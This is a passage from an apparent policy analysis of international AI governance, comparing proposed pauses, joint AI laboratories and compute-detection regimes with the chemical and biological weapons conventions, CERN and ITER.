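Some people in the AI industry want more restraint than either government has offered. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who proposed deterrence by sabotage with two co-authors, published an essay on losing control of AI. He finds it "hard to imagine" that humanity could stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He wants researchers to leave what he calls the "default path" and develop technology that gives people more autonomy. He is appealing to shared purpose, because he gives researchers a reason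 to change course whether or not their competitors do.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for the industry to pace its work at the frontier, and Anthropic supports a pause if others can verify it. That condition makes the pause reciprocal. A company that stopped alone would lose customers to competitors, and the world would be little safer if they carried on. Each company would give up much less if it could see that the others had stopped.

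A company's promises do not bind its government. If Anthropic stopped training, the American government could buy models from another company or build its own. A company can also change its promises when it gets new managers or investors, as OpenAI's plan to drop its cap on investors' returns suggests. Chinese officials would be foolish to treat one company's pledge as American restraint while the president is promising not to let anyone stifle the technology. American officials would be just as cautious about a Chinese company's pledge.

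Support from companies could still make a limit easier for a government to accept, as it probably did with CFCs. But CFC manufacturers had substitutes to sell, while an AI company that pauses has only its existing models, which competitors would gradually match.

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, reposted Wang's essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Such a law would bind American companies, unlike their own pledges, but Chinese companies could continue unless Beijing passed a similar one.

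Companies could help with the incident channel much sooner by reporting serious accidents to their governments before a law requires it. They usually learn of an accident before any official does.

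## Biological and chemical weapons: a shared prohibition with and without inspection

Almost every government says it rejects biological and chemical weapons, so they are a good test of how much shared purpose can achieve. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*), and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 (TASS, *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*). Both treaties ban the weapons for every member, with no privileged group like the five recognized nuclear powers, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

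### What each convention requires

Both conventions define a weapon mainly by its purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, as long as the amount suits that purpose. A factory may make chlorine to treat water, but nobody may put it in a bomb.

| | Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many members never send | Compulsory for weapons and for many factories |
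| Routine inspections | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| If a member suspects another | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | A challenge inspection |
| Trade with non-members | No special limits | Bans or restrictions on listed chemicals |
| Decisions | By consensus | By vote if consensus fails |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the chemical inspections, working from three lists of chemicals. The first contains chemicals such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. The second includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The third includes phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

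In a normal year the OPCW inspects about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. At that rate it would inspect the average plant about once every twenty years, though it visits plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals far more often.

Any member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The host can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see, but it has no right to refuse the visit. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote against it within 12 hours. Under the MIRI draft for AI, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection alone.

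### The Soviet programme

The biological treaty had no inspectors, partly because the Soviet Union would not admit them and partly because the United States thought it could manage without them. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable on the battlefield, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

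The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that Soviet leaders had decided between 1969 and 1971 to start a second, larger weapons programme. The first programme, which dated from the 1920s, had used germs found in nature, while the second would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and a supposed pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat.

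One Soviet motive for breaking the treaty was suspicion of the Americans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the Soviet side seems to have believed that the United States had never ended its own programme. If so, inspections of American laboratories might have helped to keep the Soviet Union within the treaty. But Zilinskas also describes a domestic motive that foreign inspections could not have removed. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists got money for genetic engineering by promising weapons.

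Outsiders had a strong clue in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The National Security Archive recounts that the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson doubted the American explanation, especially after an American professor living in the city said he had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that even a leak would not prove a violation, because the convention allows defensive research with the same germs. Meselson's team could not visit until the 1990s, when it mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

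Defectors revealed much more. CISSM (2013) names Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's four main institutes and left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy director, who followed in 1992. By the time Pasechnik left, the new programme had run for about 17 years and employed tens of thousands of people. The MIRI draft relies partly on whistleblowers, but the Soviet case suggests that even with a large workforce, no one may come forward early. Few of these employees could have described the whole programme anyway, since even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions.

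Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1992 he publicly admitted that it had violated the convention. Russia, the United States and Britain then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits soon stopped, and the main Russian military laboratories stayed closed to visitors. Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials again claim that the Soviet work was purely defensive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought Russia might have kept part of the offensive programme, but they conceded that nobody outside knew what its three military laboratories had done since 1992.

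### Why the inspection plan failed in 2001

After Yeltsin's admission, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add inspectors. The draft would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, receive occasional visits, and face investigations if another member accused them of cheating. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft, and the talks collapsed.

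The United States argued that the inspections would not catch cheaters. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a single bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a thousand in five hours and a million in ten. A country can keep a tiny sample, grow enough for a weapon when it wants one, and clean the equipment afterwards. The same fermenter can also make vaccine. The Pentagon had recently built a small germ plant in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to learn whether anyone could detect such a project.

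The other American objection was that inspectors would see too much. Drug companies feared losing trade secrets, which are unusually easy to steal in biology because someone could pick up a valuable production strain on a swab and a competitor could then grow it. The government also had biodefence projects that it considered legal but wanted to keep secret, including the Nevada plant.

Inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive, given the trade-off between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Supporters of the protocol could still answer that a cheater who expects visits has to spend more on concealment and makes more mistakes. The United States was comparing the draft with reliable detection, though the actual alternative was no inspection.

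The members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports broad support for the group's draft but objections from Iran and Russia. Since the group works by consensus, either country can block the result. The United States has also raised concerns about the words "legally binding". Members also disagree about trade, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

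By the end of August, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed parts bind nobody if the whole draft fails. The final session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". If the draft is adopted, members would set up another group to discuss verification, but there would still be no inspectors.

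### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

Chemical companies had trade secrets too, yet by the early 1990s the main American and European industry associations supported the chemical treaty. The industry had a reputation to repair, because in the 1980s Iraq had attacked Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers with mustard gas and nerve agents made with equipment and ingredients from Western suppliers. Governments responded with export controls, which burdened honest companies as well.

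Negotiators also let the companies help write the rules. Governments and industry representatives met in Canberra in 1989, and several countries ran trial inspections at working plants. The companies could see what information inspectors needed and object to giving them more. The final rules let a plant protect confidential information, and inspectors can often settle a question by checking that a listed chemical is absent, without learning how the plant makes its products.

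The limits on trade with non-members gave chemical companies another reason to support the treaty. The American industry association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Shared purpose had produced the ban, but the prospect of losing customers helped bring in the United States, which had the second-largest stockpile. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable benefit, which may partly explain why their attitude differed from that of chemical companies.

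Like chemical companies, AI companies have reputations to protect and foreign customers to lose, so they might well accept inspectors who check a few facts without copying their models. They would find a ban on superintelligence much harder to support, because some of them regard superintelligence as their main goal, whereas nerve gas was a negligible part of the chemical business.

### What inspection achieved, and Syria

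Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched their destruction. The United States destroyed the last declared munition at a depot in Kentucky in July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's extended deadline. Other members complained but did not punish the United States, which was clearly trying to finish a slow and expensive job. Chayes and Chayes would attribute the delay to a lack of capacity.

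The destruction of so many usable weapons is much better evidence that a treaty works than the restraint of countries that never wanted any. Still, Russia and the United States held most of these weapons, and both had come to see them as dangerous to store and of little military use. The figure also includes only the weapons that governments chose to declare.

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have accused others of cheating. The accuser might have to reveal how its spies found the site, and the accused might demand a visit in return. A failed search could also help a guilty country. Suppose a government suspects ten countries, eight of them are cheating, and inspectors would find proof at half of the guilty sites. Inspections would catch four cheaters but give clean reports to the other four and to the two innocent countries, so four of the six clean reports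 would go to cheaters.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of military force. In August of that year, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and disarm. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. This was a success for enforcement, and inspectors could check the result.

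But Syria had not declared everything. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the government dropped chlorine on its opponents in the following years and used sarin again in April 2017. Syria could legally keep chlorine to purify water. The Syrian government denied every attack, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the team that had identified those responsible.

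The OPCW can make decisions by vote, which allowed its members to act against Syria. In 2018 they created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons, over Russia's objection, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could have blocked both steps under the biological convention's consensus rule. But losing its vote was a very light penalty for a government fighting for survival. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, but the strikes did not immediately end the chlorine attacks. Inspectors gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

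### Do shared goals produce strong treaties?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a large inspectorate and the Biological Weapons Convention has none, although their goals are almost equally clear and their members are nearly the same. The two conventions therefore give only partial support to the argument, made by some supporters of an AI treaty, that the details can wait because countries that clearly share a goal will negotiate a strong treaty.

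Timing explains only part of the difference. Moscow rejected foreign inspectors in 1972 but was willing to accept them by the late 1980s, so a biological treaty written in 1993 might have been stronger. Yet the biological protocol failed in 2001, when the Cold War was over and chemical inspectors were already at work. The most important remaining differences seem to be that chemical weapons require larger plants and stocks, which inspectors can find more easily, and that industry had helped design the chemical rules.

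A shared goal therefore seems to help governments agree on a prohibition, but their agreement to inspections depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating at an acceptable cost. The argument also relies on governments being sincere about their stated goals. The Soviet Union endorsed the ban on biological weapons while building its largest biological weapons programme.

### What the norm achieved without inspectors

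CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. No government now openly claims a right to them, and those accused of having them deny it. Governments also denied having such weapons before the treaty. In 1938 the Soviet marshal Kliment Voroshilov boasted that his country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind. Zilinskas reports that Kremlin leaders were dismayed, because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons.

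A government that hides a weapon can't use it to frighten enemies or impress its own citizens, and it has to keep its scientists from publishing. The norm has therefore probably made biological weapons less attractive even to governments that felt no moral objection. It may also have encouraged some insiders to talk, though defectors have many reasons for leaving.

However, it is hard to say how many programmes the norm prevented. Armies may have avoided germs simply because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. We also know only about the programmes that someone exposed. South Africa's came to light after the end of apartheid, and Iraq's after it lost a war. If five governments had each started a secret programme ten years ago, with a 5 percent chance of exposure every year, on average two would have been exposed by now and three would still be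 hidden. An observer who knew of those two could not tell whether others existed.

### Is there a comparable rejection of superintelligence?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and under control, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In 2026 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a treaty.

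These appeals show support for the idea well beyond one profession or party, but a statement by private citizens does not commit any government. The proposed ban is also conditional. A signatory of the 2025 statement might welcome superintelligence once researchers could control it, whereas the weapons conventions forbid biological and chemical weapons however safely someone might handle them. The conditions may make the ban easier to support, but a government could decide that its own scientists have met them.

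Finke notes that many leading figures in AI from both the United States and China signed an earlier statement, from 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He uses this to justify assuming that governments in an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. That reading is generous, because the heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement and carried on building more capable models.

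Polls suggest considerable public unease about AI in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted a ban, published a survey of 2,000 American adults with its 2025 statement. In that survey, 64 percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 percent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Neither poll shows how many people would still support restrictions if they led to higher prices or a Chinese lead.

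There is much less evidence from China. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online surveys in China tend to reach richer and more urban people, and someone who likes today's chatbots might still oppose superintelligence. Finke finds little data on support for limits in most countries outside the United States and Britain.

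Developers' behaviour shows more clearly than the polls whether a norm against superintelligence exists. Soviet scientists hid their biological weapons work behind a drug company because their government did not dare to admit it. Meta, by contrast, named a laboratory after superintelligence in 2025 and used the name to recruit staff. A government or company that seeks superintelligence can still say so in public and expect investment and praise. Many people may reject the goal, but those able to pursue it do not yet share a norm against it.

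If such a norm did develop, secrecy would probably hinder an AI project less than it hindered a weapons programme. A hidden stock of anthrax is of little use to its owner until someone releases it or threatens to, but a government could use a hidden superintelligence every day to plan military operations, break into networks or design new technology without revealing it.

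## CERN and proposals for a joint AI laboratory

Under several proposals, governments would build advanced AI together, whereas the weapons conventions only require them to refrain from certain activities. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in the 1950s.

### Why members keep paying

CERN began because building bigger particle accelerators required money from several governments. Belfield describes how the cost exceeded the budgets of research groups, then universities, and finally small European countries.

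CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires members to pay according to their average national income over three recent years. Their contributions for 2026 total 1.23 billion Swiss francs, according to CERN. Germany pays the most, 252 million francs, and gets the use of a laboratory that costs about five times as much. A country that joins late must also pay towards the equipment that others have already bought, so it gains little by waiting. Two-thirds of the members can expel one that does not meet its obligations. CERN can check from its own accounts whether members have paid, so it does not need inspectors for this.

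All this is mutual benefit, but CERN's members also show some shared purpose. CERN excused Ukraine from its whole contribution for the year because of the war, and the member states covered the gap in proportion to their own shares (CERN 2026).

CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available. Members therefore need not fear that they are paying for another member's weapons or that another member will keep a discovery to itself. A frontier AI laboratory could hardly make either promise, because its models would have military uses and publishing their parameters would give everyone access to the models.

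### The break with Russia

About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, although Russia was an observer and not a member. The cooperation began in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), and continued through more than two decades of the Cold War.

CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. Its cooperation agreement with Russia would have renewed automatically for another five years, but in December 2023 the member governments decided to let it lapse, although the dispute was not about physics (CERN, 2023). The agreement ended on 30 November 2024.

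Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 of the scientists found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace the 2.3 million francs a year that Russia paid toward running the experiments, and equipment worth 50 million francs that it had promised. The annual sum is about 0.2 percent of what the members pay, so the break was affordable.

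CERN's break with Russia was incomplete. CERN kept a separate agreement with an international institute in Dubna, near Moscow, that gets nearly 80 percent of its budget from Russia, though CERN and the institute can't start new projects together. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on one of CERN's experiments, objects that the Dubna institute works with Russian institutes sanctioned for supporting the military. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wants to keep a channel of communication open. Sasha Glazov, who comes from Dubna, worries that young physicists shut out of CERN may use their skills for Russian military aims instead.

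Glazov's worry would be much more serious in AI. Russia could not take CERN's accelerator with it, but researchers leaving a joint AI laboratory would know how to train its models, and their government would have a new reason to build its own. A political quarrel unrelated to AI could therefore turn a partner into a competitor that uses what it learned in the partnership.

### ITER and the price of sharing out the work

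Russia still takes part in ITER, a fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France. One reason may be that Russia makes some of the reactor's parts. ITER's members contribute mainly components instead of money, and six of them make pieces of the magnets, according to Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*. ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, says that no member's parts are indispensable but that finding substitutes could cause delays.

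This gives every government work for its own industry and makes members harder to expel, but it is a poor way to build a reactor. Michel Claessens, an ITER scholar, says every country insisted on making critical components, which led to a bad division of the work. The estimated cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion. The estimate is uncertain because most governments don't have to publish what their components cost.

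ITER was originally due for completion in 2016. The first plasma experiments should now begin in 2034, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel meant to produce large amounts of fusion power, should start in 2039, according to SoylentNews. Shared manufacturing caused part of the delay, but engineers also found cracks in the reactor's thermal shield and decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe.

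CERN's members contribute cash, which lets the laboratory choose its suppliers, but they still watch where the money goes. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* compares each country's share of supply contracts with its share of the budget. A country that pays 10 percent of the budget and wins 8 percent of the contracts scores 0.8, which counts as "poorly balanced". Members of an AI laboratory would probably also want contracts, data centres and jobs in return. A delay of several years is bearable in fusion, but an AI laboratory that fell that far behind would have little to offer its members.

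### CERN does not stop anyone

CERN's members are free to build their own accelerators. Under its convention, CERN has a duty to avoid duplicating the work of national laboratories, but its members have no such duty. They cooperate because the shared machine is better than any they could afford alone.

Many people who call for a "CERN for AI" want something quite different from CERN. An article in TIME, for example, proposed creating the world's only advanced AI facility. *We can prevent AI disaster* quotes a passage from the article saying that the facility would, "like CERN", take the development of advanced AI away from private firms, although CERN never took particle physics away from anyone.

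If three companies are racing to develop AI and governments set up a joint laboratory on CERN's terms, the race will have four developers. To end the race, the governments would also have to close or absorb the three companies. Members would then be giving up their own programmes, and CERN's record provides little evidence about whether they would keep a promise to do so.

### Three designs

The plan in TIME comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The third design comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) and is for countries other than the United States and China. The University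 of Oxford's AI governance group published the paper.

| | MAGIC | Belfield's allied project | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that accepts the ban | The United States, allied democracies and companies | Mid-sized countries with AI industries |
| Funding | Member states, with no formula | Governments, companies and investors | Money, chips, data or staff, perhaps in CERN-like proportions |
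| Who controls the models | The consortium | Mainly the US government | The members jointly |
| Outsiders | May not do frontier training or buy AI chips from members | China stays out, and the project gets the best chips first | May carry on as before |

MAGIC would be the only body allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same limit as in the MIRI draft, and the ban on everyone else would need similar policing. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and stop if it could not. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that the worldwide limit on computation would let the researchers do this without being drawn into a race.

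MAGIC would be far more secretive than CERN. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, its scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison. Even member countries would receive results only after vetting. The first benefits would be scientific, such as new medicines, followed by a share of the profits if general-purpose systems proved safe.

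Belfield rejects CERN as a precedent because frontier AI has so many military uses. He prefers the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies whose access and contracts depended on what they paid, though he admits the program is notorious for delays and overspending. His proposed project would begin with one pilot model and buy more chips only if that went well. Private companies could legally continue on their own, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to it. Members would use the finished models over the internet or receive copies through licensed organizations, somewhat like a central enrichment plant sending fuel to power stations.

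The Oxford blueprint is closest to CERN because it bans nothing. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities where appointed managers can make decisions quickly. Members could license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The main aim is independence, because a country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access in a dispute, and one that avoids them could fall behind economically and militarily.

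### One race fewer, or one more?

MAGIC would do the most of the three to end the race, provided both the United States and China joined. They would lose little by sharing results that can be copied, such as a cancer drug, which works just as well if another country has it too. But a military lead loses its value once a rival has the same technology. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave political feasibility aside, so they don't explain why the leading country would agree to join.

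Belfield's project could end the race among its members but would leave China outside. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that a coalition of democracies would be more feasible than a global project under the UN and would need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, but that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. The author still tentatively prefers the coalition.

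Belfield expects the coalition's lead to be so large that it would not have to rush its safety work. He also thinks China would fear a joint project less than a purely American one. If allies and companies had to know when each training run began, an American president could hardly plan in secret to use the project for a surprise attack. The project could also show China edited versions of its risk assessments.

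This would probably reassure China a little. But Belfield himself thinks a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes. A larger lead makes it easier for the coalition to slow down, but it also gives China more reason to consider such threats.

The Oxford project would add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete by making more trustworthy models and attracting researchers who dislike how companies work, which might push other developers to improve. Yet they warn that time to act is running out, which is the usual argument for moving fast.

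### Who would control the laboratory?

Belfield accepts that his project would concentrate power by reducing the number of leading developers from perhaps four to one. He argues that rising costs are already concentrating power, and that several governments would supervise a joint project more openly than a single government would. He also wants Congress and the courts to oversee it.

The allies would have limited influence, however, because Washington would consult them but make the decisions, and the computers would be in the United States under American guard. Their main protection is the right to withdraw money, chips and staff. That threat is strong while the project still needs these contributions, but much weaker once a powerful model is in an American data centre. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, but the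 United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb afterwards.

Hardware could give allies firmer control. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several parties approve it with cryptographic signatures. If the project used these chips, each ally could have a veto over training, though not necessarily over what the Americans did with the finished model.

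MAGIC would have the same problem on a larger scale, because no other laboratory could lawfully compete with it. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight, but strict secrecy would make it hard for voters or outside scientists to notice mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues would consider splitting the work among fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. That would allow more approaches to safety but give spies more places to break into.

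### What the money would buy

Abecassis and colleagues project the hardware and training costs of a leading AI system. The last row below shows how much Germany would pay towards one training run and one cluster if it contributed 20.4 percent, its current share at CERN.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One leading cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |
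| Germany's share of both | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

Germany could afford these sums, but they exclude staff costs, and a laboratory needs many experiments and often several large training runs a year to stay at the frontier. The projections may also be too low, since Dario Amodei expected single training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest a combined $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 500 times CERN's annual contributions, though it overstates what frontier training costs because much of the money will go on serving customers. Still, the European Union's AI infrastructure commitments, which Abecassis and colleagues put at more than €20 billion, come to about 3 percent of the four companies' total.

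These figures also weaken Belfield's case for sharing costs. In 2024 he thought a project costing hundreds of billions would mean "betting the company", even for the largest firms. Two years later the four companies plan to invest an average of about $180 billion each in a single year. CERN's members pooled their money because none could afford the machine alone. Germany or Canada still could not afford an AI project on this scale alone, but the United States already has companies that can pay for one.

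Abecassis and colleagues would have their partnership concentrate on reliability and new methods, and they don't claim it could match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. They also count on talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, this figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, many of whom might not come home. Even a project that stayed behind the frontier would leave its members with better infrastructure and more skilled staff. It could also give them a usable model if a foreign supplier cut them off, though not an equal say over how the leaders develop AI.

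Getting enough chips is a more immediate difficulty. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing capacity equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans five large sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that American companies sell much of the hardware. The US government could therefore delay a project meant to make its members independent of the United States.

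The members could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips in return. Belfield thinks this might persuade Washington to include its allies in an American project, but he doubts that the East Asian members could carry out the threat, because they rely on the United States for defence against China.

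## Why each basis is weaker for widely spread, dual-use AI

A joint laboratory could end the race to build advanced AI only if nobody else could train an equally capable model without permission. Bans and bargains face the same problem. Four features determine how serious it is, and the earlier regimes differed widely on them.

| | Can others see a breach? | Can they tell permitted from forbidden use? | Who is able to breach? | Can members withhold benefits? |
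|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Usually at declared sites, less often elsewhere | Yes, with inspections | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants | Partly (fuel, reactors, alliances) |
| CFCs | Yes, in the atmosphere, after a delay | Mostly, because few uses remain legal | Chemical producers, mostly known | Yes (trade, funding) |
| Battleships and long-range missiles | Yes | Mostly | A few great powers | Only their own restraint |
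| Chemical weapons | Often, if the stock is large | Often, with inspections | Countries with a chemical industry | Yes (trade in listed chemicals) |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Seldom | Countries with modern laboratories | Very little |
| CERN | Yes, in its accounts | Rarely an issue | Member governments | Yes (use of the laboratory) |
| AI training on 10,000 chips | The site usually, its use only with inspections | By the amount of computation, not by purpose | Owners of large data centres | New chips yes, open models no |
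| AI training on 100 chips | Probably not | Hardly | Many companies and universities | Hardly, once they own the chips |

A training run on 10,000 chips resembles work in a nuclear plant. Outsiders can usually find the building, inspectors can check what happens inside, and suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment. A run on 100 chips is closer to growing germs in an ordinary laboratory. The most capable models still need far more than 10,000 chips, but better algorithms keep lowering the number needed for a given capability.

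### Uses that look alike

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) suggests that two more specific properties matter.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether factories make the military and civilian versions the same way, where armed forces keep theirs, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

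Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way and compared the attempts to control them.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to verify | Warships and aircraft: agreements that avoid intrusive inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

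They call the last combination a "dead zone". In space, for example, a net for collecting debris looks much like a device for disabling a satellite. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War and failed.

Vaynman and Volpe's sample of 24 technologies is small, and anyone classifying them today already knows which negotiations failed, which could bias the classification. They also deliberately leave out politics, so their theory describes obstacles to agreement but doesn't predict outcomes. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that governments can ban weapons even when military and civilian uses of the underlying technology look alike, though they have not managed to set up inspections.

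AI as a whole belongs in the dead zone. A model that repairs software and one that breaks into it need the same chips and much the same training, and turning the first into the second may take little more than new instructions. Banks, hospitals and armies all use such models.

To enforce a limit on frontier training, however, inspectors only have to distinguish large training runs, which relatively few sites can carry out, from other computing. They don't have to separate military from civilian work. This makes frontier training more like nuclear technology, where governments have accepted intrusive inspections because inspectors would see little besides nuclear work. The comparison is imperfect, because a data centre that trains a model this month may handle the records of banks and ministries next month.

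### How small a site can outsiders find?

Enforcement requires detecting breaches. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the work of preventing breaches into three tasks: monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the first two to become more expensive as smaller clusters become dangerous, and the third may become impossible.

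Their main finding, from July 2026, is that facilities are still "mostly detectable" down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph without the host's permission. An image classifier they cite recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four is very few, but the result makes sense because smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

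Finding a data centre would not show whether it was training AI, so inspectors would still have to visit. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories draw as much power.

Sales records help show who owns advanced AI chips, and researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A survey using public sources matched only 15 percent of the chips to the buildings that housed them, though it looked only for very large sites.

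The figure of 10,000 chips rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and do not ask how the United States and China would check each other's work.

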